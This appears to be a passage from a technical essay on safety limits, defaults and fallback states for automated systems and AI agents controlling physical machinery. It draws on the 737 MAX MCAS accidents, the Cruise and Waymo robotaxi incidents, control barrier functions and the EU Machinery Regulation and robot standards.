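Only the limit on the flask's contents counts acid that the agent did not add. If a student has already added 50 ml by hand, the agent's count still starts at zero, and the other two limits would let it add 20 ml in the next hour. A balance under the flask would show that there is room for only 10 ml more. MCAS had a similar flaw, because it moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of the stabilizer's current position.

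A limit per period also depends on when the count restarts. If the driver restarts the count every hour on the hour, the agent can add four doses just before 11:00 and four just after, which makes 40 ml in eight minutes. A running total for the previous 60 minutes prevents this. The count should also continue after an interruption. If it returns to zero whenever a technician pauses the pump, every attempt to intervene gives the agent a new allowance, as happened with MCAS.

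### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigators, lists four assumptions behind Boeing's hazard assessment:

- pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls;
- this would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column;
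- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Based on them, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the equipment, procedures and training have to provide.

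Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by making the stabilizer move as MCAS would. KNKT reports that the pilots could counter the movement with the column alone, without using the switches that cut power to the trim motor. After Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°, it rated the low-speed case "minor". It kept the earlier high-speed results because the limit there had barely changed.

These tests did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that such a fault sets off. KNKT describes two hazards in detail, one activation up to the limit and three seconds of movement (about 0.8°), neither of which is a series of activations.

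### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the stall warning, and it shook for nearly the whole flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. About a minute after take-off, the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer found the checklist page nearly four minutes later, after repeated exchanges with air traffic control. By then MCAS had already acted, but the procedure for a runaway stabilizer is separate from the one for unreliable airspeed.

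A minute before the recording ended, the first officer took over the controls from the captain. The corrections became too short at about that time.

Boeing had meant every MAX to display a warning when the two angle sensors disagreed. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020. The warning did not require the crew to act, so it might not have saved the flight, but it would have drawn their attention to the sensor.

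The pilots had also lost a familiar protection. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabilizer from moving the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot pulls. As with the Therac-25, the new software came with less hardware protection than the previous model had.

According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew apparently used the right switches to cut power to the trim motor after the second MCAS activation. But the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, so the motor probably had power again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

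Repetition makes human reaction a much weaker layer of protection. If a crew fully corrects an activation 99% of the time, its chance of correcting 26 in a row is 77% (0.99²⁶). One missed correction would not have been fatal, but it would have left less margin for error on the next activation. The 77% estimate is optimistic because the 26th correction, after ten minutes of alarms, would be harder than the first.

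On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and reached their destination. After the accident, the FAA concluded from this one success that an average crew could deal with the fault using existing procedures. As an interim measure, it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure.

### The certified correction

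FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

| Limit | Original MCAS | Corrected MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 2.5° | 2.5° |
| Per period | None, because each correction by a pilot reset it | 2.5° in total until the angle of attack falls well below the threshold |
| On the resulting state | None | MCAS switches off if the stabilizer has moved too far from where it started |

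The limit per action has not changed. Pilots can still interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but doing so no longer lets it move the stabilizer another 2.5°. The limit on the stabilizer's position leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to fly level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this limit to be needed, given the other changes.

The software now also compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The difference was about 21° on the Lion Air flight and 59° on the Ethiopian one, so this check would probably have stopped MCAS on both. A smaller threshold would cause needless shutdowns, because the air does not flow identically past the two sides of the aircraft. With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which one is wrong, but it can safely switch MCAS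 off because the aircraft rarely needs it.

The comparison won't catch an error that affects both sensors equally, such as the same miscalibration in each. The other limits would still apply in that case. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

### Authority below that of the correcting layer

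The new limit on the stabilizer's position suggests that default limits should prevent an automatic system from doing more than the person or system expected to correct it can undo. OpenAPS follows a similar rule by keeping the insulin rate low enough for a person to offset by eating.

Suppose a flask has a 500-watt heater and a cooling loop that can remove 300 watts. If the agent turns the heater to full power, the flask will keep warming even with the cooling at its maximum. If nobody has set a power limit, the driver could default to a limit of 250 watts. A technician who notices a problem can then cool the flask even if the heater won't switch off.

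The designer has to measure the correcting layer at its weakest. On the MAX, each nose-down movement of the stabilizer used up some of the elevators' ability to counteract it. The hand-operated trim wheel is also easier to turn at lower speeds, according to the FAA's revised procedures, so it helps a crew less in a fast descent. Some actions, such as adding acid to a flask, can't be reversed, so their limit has to come from what the sample can tolerate.

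A strict limit may leave a system with too little authority to do its job. Boeing raised the limit from 0.6° to 2.5° because the stabilizer has less effect at low speeds. The corrected design largely avoids this problem, because it allows the same large movement when the aircraft needs it but prevents repeated movements from adding up.

### Design, maintenance and training

Investigators disagree about how much the software was to blame. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) summarises the Indonesian findings as a mixture of design and pilot failures, although KNKT states that its reports are not meant to imply blame. Maintenance contributed too. A workshop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed when installing it. KNKT confirmed that the standard installation test would have revealed the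 error, but could not establish whether anyone had done the test properly.

AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing, and that their French and American counterparts criticised them for it. The NTSB argued that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It also pointed out that Boeing had sent every MAX operator information about MCAS four months before the crash.

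Other reviews focused on how the aircraft was approved. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "faulty technical assumptions" by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report, but an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, was also critical. Reuters quotes its finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received.

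The design probably deserves the largest share of the blame, because it was common to both accidents. Better maintenance could have prevented the Lion Air crash, but not the Ethiopian one if the NTSB is right that a bird damaged the sensor. Better training might have saved both aircraft, but with the original software, a crew would have had to respond correctly every time a sensor failed.

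## When stopping is the wrong default

The corrected software on the 737 MAX can switch MCAS off when the sensors disagree, because the pilots can fly without it. A driverless car has no one on board to take over. Fortune (2025) cites Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that companies generally program such cars to stop and ask for remote help when the software cannot work out what to do.

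Stopping by default makes sense only if a stopped car does little harm. In December 2025, driverless cars across San Francisco stood still when they should have moved, and some blocked emergency vehicles. The opposite error happened there in October 2023, when a driverless car moved instead of staying still.

### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), with her trapped underneath.

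Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities commission. Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car responded the way its designers had chosen for a different kind of collision.

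| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one wheel is out of step with the others and starts a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but move to the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side collision. The software worked out the point of impact from its last tracking data, recorded when the pedestrian was so close that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. As a result, the software placed her beside the car.

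A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

When choosing its response, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its failure to recognise her as a person made no difference at that point. It apparently had no similarly restrictive default for the location of the impact, and poor data led to the milder response. A more restrictive rule would have treated every impact as frontal unless good data placed it elsewhere.

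The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a check designed for another purpose. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, and the car's software classified the difference in wheel speeds as a failed sensor. Without that check, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces crash risk, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving, since they connected within about five seconds. He also suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the decision to have the car move on its own.

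The rule that compares the two kinds of error strongly favours waiting here. Suppose that blocking a lane for a few minutes costs $1,000 in delays, and that dragging a person does harm equivalent to $5 million. The car should stay still if the chance that somebody is underneath it is above about 1 in 5,000 (1,000 / 5,001,000). Just after a car has hit something that may be a person, the chance is surely much higher.

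Cruise updated the software and filed a recall that November.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it should go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of a power outage. But the outage also caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, creating a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller outages.

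Such a backlog can form without an extreme number of requests. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, each of whom can answer one request a minute. (Waymo's Bay Area fleet has just over 800 cars, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.) If each car sends one request every two hours, about seven arrive each minute, and the workers can easily keep up.

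In a power cut, each car might send the staff a request after every 20 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 40 requests would arrive each minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the fleet has stopped. Each car then drives for 20 minutes and waits for about 20.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* ("The traffic lights went out, and the robotaxis froze"), which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet was only about half that size, so the figure probably counts stops. SFCTA also says people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including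 the one at the substation.

City staff could not easily get the cars moved either. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, says that in that situation staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

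The cost of a needless stop by a self-driving car depends on how many other cars are stopping. If a crash at a junction costs $1 million and a short wait costs $10, a car should ask for confirmation when the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 100,000. If the streets are already jammed and each wait costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. A company that sets its default while running a few cars will probably choose a threshold near the first figure, and may not notice that it has become too low until a large part of the fleet stops at once.

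Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional power outages, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo product director tells city leaders that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff at these junctions.

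This should prevent the same backlog, but a mistaken message could now affect the whole fleet. If power returns to one district while the message stays in force, a car whose cameras cannot make out a red light against the sun might treat the light as dark and take its turn. Giving the message an expiry time would help, as it does with OpenAPS's temporary insulin rates.

A different emergency could still overload the remote staff. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. After an earthquake, some roads might be damaged, so a general instruction to keep driving could be dangerous, and many cars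 would need human help at the same time.

Waiting also uses energy. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) describes how Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. QuEra's paused experiments could wait until morning, but a car in a traffic lane needs a limit on how long it waits and enough charge to park when that limit expires.

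### An emergency stop that leaves the arm moving

A stop command does not always stop a machine at once. The BenchCel is a laboratory robot that moves sample plates between instruments. Its emergency stop disables the motors, but Agilent's *Emergency stops* warns that the arm may have enough momentum to keep moving until it reaches the end of its travel or hits something. If an arm is moving at half a metre per second and friction slows it by one metre per second every second, it will travel another 12.5 centimetres before it stops.

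An emergency stop may cause the robot to drop a plate, so Agilent tells users not to use it to pause a run and warns that they might not be able to resume the run afterwards. After a stop, the software offers choices that include "Retry" and "Ignore and continue". An agent that can choose "Ignore and continue" could resume the run with a plate on the floor and dispense liquid where the plate should have been.

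An agent that is merely unsure should use the ordinary pause command, which lets the motors bring the arm to a controlled stop. It should still use the emergency stop if someone is in danger.

### Correcting a command instead of stopping

Software can often change a dangerous command into a safe one. Clamping does this with a fixed limit. A control barrier function uses a limit that tightens as the danger gets closer:

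1. The designer defines a safety margin, h, that must stay at or above zero.
2. The software allows only commands for which h falls no faster than αh per second. The designer chooses α (alpha), a positive number.
3. If the AI's command breaks this rule, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

As h gets smaller, it has to fall more slowly, so it approaches zero without going below it.

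Suppose a mobile robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from people. The margin is h = distance − 0.2. If the person is standing still, h falls at the speed at which the robot approaches. With α = 1 per second, the rule is

speed ≤ 1 × (distance − 0.2).

If the AI asks for 1.0 metre per second, the robot gets these speeds:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed | Speed the robot gets |
|---|---|---|
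| 2.0 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

A simple emergency stop set to act at one metre would halt the robot there until the person moved. The barrier function slows the robot but restricts only movement towards the person, so the robot can still back away or go around them.

If the robot is already too close, the rule requires it to retreat. At 0.1 metres, h is −0.1, so the highest permitted speed of approach is −0.1 metres per second. The robot must therefore back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster, and a command to stand still would break the rule.

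### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation is only as accurate as the measured distance. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too far, a person at 0.5 metres appears to be at 0.8, and the rule allows 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.3. The rule would not require a full stop until the sensor read 0.2 metres, by which time the robot would have hit the person. A designer who knows the sensor can be wrong by this much can increase the minimum distance from 0.2 to 0.5 metres.

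A larger minimum does not help if the sensor freezes. With the reading stuck at one metre, the rule keeps allowing 0.8 metres per second, and the robot reaches the person in 1.25 seconds. The system also needs a watchdog that stops the robot when readings are out of date.

If the person in the example walks towards the robot at one metre per second from a metre away, h falls faster than the permitted 0.8 per second even if the robot stops, so the robot would have to back away at 0.2 metres per second. If the designer assumed that people stand still, the robot keeps advancing at 0.8 metres per second, and the gap closes at 1.8 metres per second.

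Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* that control barrier functions intervene as little as possible, but their guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment stop being true. They therefore propose a separate layer that checks whether the robot is in conditions it has been certified for. That layer could, for example, keep the robot out of a corridor where people are likely to walk towards it.

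α has to match the brakes. The permitted speed is α times h, and h falls at the robot's speed, so a robot that follows the rule exactly decelerates at α times its current speed. At 0.8 metres per second with α = 1, this is a gentle 0.8 metres per second squared.

With α = 10, the rule starts to slow a robot travelling at one metre per second when it is 0.3 metres from the person. It then requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration due to gravity. A robot that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it would come to rest 5 centimetres from the person.

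If nobody sets α, the software's default applies. A default of zero means the robot can never move closer to anyone. A default of infinity allows any speed until the margin h reaches zero, at which point the software multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN. A driver that corrects only speeds greater than the limit would then pass on the AI's original command, because a greater-than comparison with NaN is always false.

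Some commands can't be made safe with a small change. If an agent chooses the wrong chemical, adding half as much may still ruin the sample, so the device driver has to reject the command. A barrier function would probably not have helped the pedestrian under Cruise's car either, because the software would have calculated the safety margin from the same wrong position.

### Hitachi's guardrail

On 15 September 2026, the Japanese company Hitachi announced a system that combines correction with a separate stop. It is meant for AI that controls infrastructure such as factories, energy systems and railways, where needless stops can disrupt service. According to Mynavi News, the system works in two stages.

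While engineers design a plant, the system uses specifications and structural information to map how equipment, functions and controls relate. It uses this map to analyse hazards and derive safety constraints, such as limits on speed, stopping margin and distance to obstacles. During operation, it checks each command against these constraints with a control barrier function and changes the command only as much as needed to meet them. If no correction would be enough, a safety device on a system separate from the AI stops the equipment.

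Hitachi tested this in a simulation of automated vehicles working among people and other machines, and reported 89% fewer excessive stops than with conventional emergency stopping. In the earlier example, an agent's limit caused 100 needless stops and 10 necessary ones a year. The same reduction would leave 11 needless stops, so nearly half of all stops would be necessary, compared with one in 11 before.

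Mynavi News gives no figures for collisions or for dangerous commands that got through. These matter at least as much as the number of stops, because a system could avoid stops by accepting more risk. The simulation may not include frozen sensors or people who behave unexpectedly. If the specifications omit a hazard, the system might produce no constraint for it and pass the AI's command unchanged.

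The separate safety device is the most valuable part of the design, provided it does not share the barrier function's sensors. Engineers should record each correction the guardrail makes, since it could otherwise hide faults in the AI, just as the Therac-20's interlocks hid faults in its software.

### Choosing a safe state for each phase

A Simplex architecture works for Google's cooling plant because the conventional controller can take over at almost any time, but many machines have no single fallback that is always suitable. In *Physical AI Safety*, a November article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that stopping a physical action partway through can create risks of its own. Engineers should therefore approve in advance how a robot will end each action if somebody withdraws its authorisation.

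Cruise had a partial version of this. Its cars finished the trip after a minor fault, pulled over after a more serious one and stopped in their lane if the main driving system failed completely. The response depended on how well the car could still drive. On the night of the crash, the car could still drive, but moving it would endanger the person underneath.

Suppose an agent uses a robot arm to carry a flask of hot liquid from a heater and pour it into a reactor. If a supervisor withdraws the agent's permission, or the connection fails, the right response depends on the phase:

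| Phase | If everything freezes | Better exit state |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Nothing spills | Stop and apply the brakes |
| The arm is carrying the flask | The flask stays up only while the gripper holds | Keep the grip and put the flask on the nearest clear tray |
| The arm is pouring | The flask keeps pouring | Turn the flask upright, then hold it |
| The liquids are reacting | The mixture may overheat | Keep stirring and cooling, but add nothing |

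If a person reaches into the arm's path, the arm should stop even if this spills the liquid. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a withdrawn authorisation from a fault or hazard, and an action can be safe but no longer authorised. When the supervisor only withdraws authorisation, the arm usually has time to turn the flask upright before stopping.

A designer can start by asking what would happen if the machine froze in each phase and stayed frozen until somebody arrived. If the gripper can hold a flask for 30 minutes on its battery and a technician arrives in 10, holding is reasonable. At night, when nobody comes for eight hours, the arm has to put the flask down. A designer making this comparison would also have seen that a Waymo car cannot wait indefinitely in traffic.

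The fallback action must not depend on information that the failure may have removed. A robot arm needs a working camera to confirm that a tray is clear before putting a flask on it. If the camera has failed, the arm should hold the flask and call someone. Similarly, Cruise's car could not pull over safely without locating the pedestrian, and it had just lost track of her.

A restart can leave the software unable to tell which phase it is in. For this arm, the best default is probably to keep the gripper closed, leave the cooling on and refuse new movements until a person has checked the arm. This works only if the gripper stays closed without power, which the designer should confirm first.

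Some equipment already has defined exits. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the "fail position" that a device such as a valve takes when it loses power, as well as two industrial standards, PackML for machine states and ISA-88 for batch processes. Engineers still need to check that these cover the actions an AI agent can take, since a standard pause designed for a packaging line may leave a flask tilted.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the system's response with the approved plan. Short phases need their own tests. If pouring takes 5 seconds of a 100-second job, 20 random tests have a 36% chance of all missing it (0.95²⁰). The tests should use water, and should also measure how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motor. At 10 millilitres a second, a two-second delay adds 20 millilitres to the reactor after the supervisor withdraws authorisation.

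## What machinery law and robot standards require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, an interruption to a machine's power or network connection must not create a hazard, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A robot arm that opens its gripper and drops a flask of hot liquid when the network fails would probably break this rule.

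The Regulation covers powered machines with at least one moving part, so it applies to a robot arm but not to a plain laboratory heater. It mainly protects people, and protects animals, property and the environment only in some cases. It will be of little help to a researcher whose agent ruins a sample without endangering anyone.

### The duty to define limits

Annex III of the Regulation contains the health and safety requirements. Several of them affect what happens when a limit is missing:

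| Part of Annex III | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Part B, point 1(a) | The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| Section 1.1.9 | Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazard |
| Section 1.2.1, first list, point (d) | The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings if this could create a hazard |
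| Section 1.2.1, second list, point (a) | A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space" |

A safety function is one that reduces a risk, such as a speed cap that protects people near the arm.

None of these requirements sets a numerical limit. If a manufacturer sells an arm without a speed limit and its software reads the blank field as infinity, the Regulation does not substitute a default such as one metre per second. But if the arm could injure somebody by moving too fast, the manufacturer has failed in its duty and cannot truthfully sign the declaration of conformity required before sale. The effect is similar to that of an older URDF file, which won't load without a speed limit.

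However, the URDF check runs automatically, while most manufacturers assess their own machines. A manufacturer that forgot a limit may also miss the omission in its assessment, and perhaps nobody else will notice until there is an accident.

The rule on changing settings is stricter than the limits in much of today's robot software. An agent may slow a robot arm down, but it must not be able to raise the arm's speed cap if that would endanger someone. A manufacturer that keeps the cap in a start-up file the agent can edit would struggle to comply.

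The "movement space" is easy to picture. The Austrian newspaper *Heute* gives the example of a robot mower that learns as it works but must not decide to mow the pavement too (Heute's *Mähroboter*). The "task" is harder to define. If a manufacturer defines an arm's task as moving sample plates, putting a pressurised can on a burner is outside it, even if the arm stays within its permitted space. If the definition is "handling objects", the same action is arguably within it, so a vague task definition works much like a permissive default.

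### Whether a language model is "self-evolving"

Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms. The model behind a laboratory agent usually doesn't change while it works, so a narrow reading would exclude it. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* takes a broader view, in which a model with fixed parameters may still count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs, which would include almost any language model. Intertek sells compliance services, so it has an interest in a broad reading, but a cautious manufacturer would probably adopt it anyway.

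Whichever reading is right, errors in a control system's logic and foreseeable human mistakes must not lead to hazards. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid responsibility for an AI's commands by arguing that the AI has stopped learning.

The definition has more effect on who must check the machine. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor, two of which involve self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function. The law firm Gowling WLG interprets this requirement as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions (*UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026).

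Designers have a practical reason to keep the AI out of the safety functions. If a language model only chooses where a robot arm goes, and a conventional controller limits its speed, the manufacturer can probably do its own assessment of the arm. The manufacturer probably needs an outside assessor if the model also decides whether a person is close enough for the arm to slow down.

### Adding an agent to an existing arm

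When a laboratory connects a general-purpose AI agent to an arm it already owns, the manufacturer's duties may pass from the company that built the arm to the laboratory. This depends mainly on whether the laboratory has made a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

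| What the laboratory does | Who probably has the manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| Connects the agent through an interface the manufacturer planned for, and keeps the arm behind its fence | The arm's manufacturer |
| Removes the fence and connects a laser scanner to the arm's safety controller | The laboratory |
| Links the arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader so that they work as one machine | The laboratory, as manufacturer of the combined machine |
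| Builds a special rig for temporary research use in a laboratory | Nobody, because the Regulation excludes such equipment |

In the second and third cases, the laboratory has to carry out the risk assessment, define the limits and declare that the machine complies. The research exclusion covers only machinery specially designed for research, so an ordinary industrial arm doesn't qualify just because it is in a university. The company that supplies the language model probably has no manufacturer's duties in any of these cases, because it hasn't built or modified a machine.

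There is a gap between the first two cases. Suppose the agent makes the arm's movements less predictable, and the laboratory responds by adding a speed cap to its own driver. The arm's safety controller is unchanged, so this is probably not a substantial modification, and the laboratory does not become the manufacturer. The original manufacturer didn't plan the change either. It still has to ensure that connected devices don't lead to hazards, but only under conditions it can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer selling an arm in 2027 could hardly claim it did not foresee AI agents, while one that designed its arm in 2015 might have a better case.

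The laboratory still has duties to its staff under workplace safety law, and its own rules can fill some of the gap. Microsoft requires a hazard analysis for each new robot or new robot-related task, and its safety staff must approve the risk assessment before work starts. This works well when people choose the tasks, but an agent that chooses its own could produce ten new ones in an afternoon. The approval would then have to cover a defined range of tasks, and the driver would have to reject anything outside it.

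The Next Web suggested that a Model Hardware Standard file might be a regulated safety component. Under the Regulation, software can be a safety component only if somebody places it on the market independently. A file that a company distributes for other people's robot arms might therefore qualify, even if it is free, but one that a laboratory writes for its own arm probably wouldn't.

### Changes before the start date

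The EU amended the Machinery Regulation before it began to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the direct requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws.

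Critics object to the delay. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. It argues that no equivalent AI-specific duties apply to machinery until the Commission acts.

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving system that performs a safety function to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If a forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, failing to keep this record would itself break the law. But the data serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks for them, so a driver's safety representative would have no right to them under this rule. The Machinery Regulation does not yet have a close equivalent to the AI Act's requirements on training data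 and quality management.

Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which give more detail than the law. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), reviewers were checking about 670 existing standards against the new Regulation and would add restrictions where a standard did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A manufacturer that follows an old robot standard therefore can't assume that its AI controller complies. The Commission's guide is also unfinished, and IBF Solutions, a compliance firm, warns that the published draft chapters may change.

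CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for postponing section 1.1.9, among other provisions, because the standards would arrive too late. That section requires the arm's manufacturer to consider connected devices, so a delay would widen the gap for laboratories that add agents. Industry associations also wanted to delay outside assessment of AI safety systems until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed both requests. In August 2026, after the amendment had entered into force, EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date.

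### A speed limit for work near people

Unlike the Regulation, robot standards sometimes set numerical limits. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has long limited speed to 250 millimetres per second in reduced-speed manual mode, which people use when they stand near an arm to teach or test its movements. In this mode, the arm moves only while the person holds down a switch.

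If the person takes half a second to notice a wrong movement and let go, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres at 250 mm/s, or a metre at two metres per second, before it starts to brake. The 250 mm/s ceiling is a restrictive default for untested movements, and it applies whether or not the programmer has thought about speed.

The 250 mm/s limit does not protect people when an agent runs the arm in automatic mode, where the risk assessment has to determine the speed. A laboratory could still require a first run at 250 mm/s, with a person holding the switch, for every program an agent writes. For a program with 200 movements of one metre each, that run would take about 13 minutes, compared with less than 2 at full speed. The delay is small if the laboratory then uses the program for months, but it is a serious obstacle if the agent writes a new program for every sample.

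ISO 10218 also requires safety functions to have a stated reliability. Its 2011 edition generally required "performance level d", which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (500 years at 2,000 working hours a year). It also generally required a design in which no single fault disables the function. An ordinary Python driver with a speed check has no such rating, because nobody has established how often it fails. ISO revised the standard in 2025, so a designer should take the current requirements, including the speed ceiling, from the new edition.

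Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must be available in every operating mode and must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A designer therefore can't rely on it in place of a speed limit. Releasing the stop button must not restart the machine. Microsoft's internal workplace rules require every robot system to have an emergency stop that is independent of its protective stop. They also prohibit mobile robots from stopping where they block emergency exits or fire equipment.

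### AI in safety functions

Standards bodies are still working out how AI fits into functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions and their failures. NVIDIA leads work on a specification for this, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which it described in 2026 as "emerging". It was also contributing to ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that must balance actively, such as humanoids. Neither gives manufacturers the settled basis that ISO 10218 provides for ordinary robot arms.

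Balancing robots need their own rules because cutting the power does not make them safe. A fixed arm brakes and stays where it is, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The controller that keeps it upright must continue running during the stop, so a designer cannot switch it off and rely on a separate device. The Machinery Regulation partly allows for this by letting an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid could, for example, kneel before its motors lose power.

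Under an older standard, IEC 61508, ordinary software that shares a computer with a safety function has to meet the same requirements as the safety function unless the designer can show that the two are sufficiently independent. A large language model could hardly meet those requirements, so in practice a designer has to separate it from the safety function.

Security agencies have reached a similar position. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the partners, says the guidance covers AI based on machine learning and language models, including agents.

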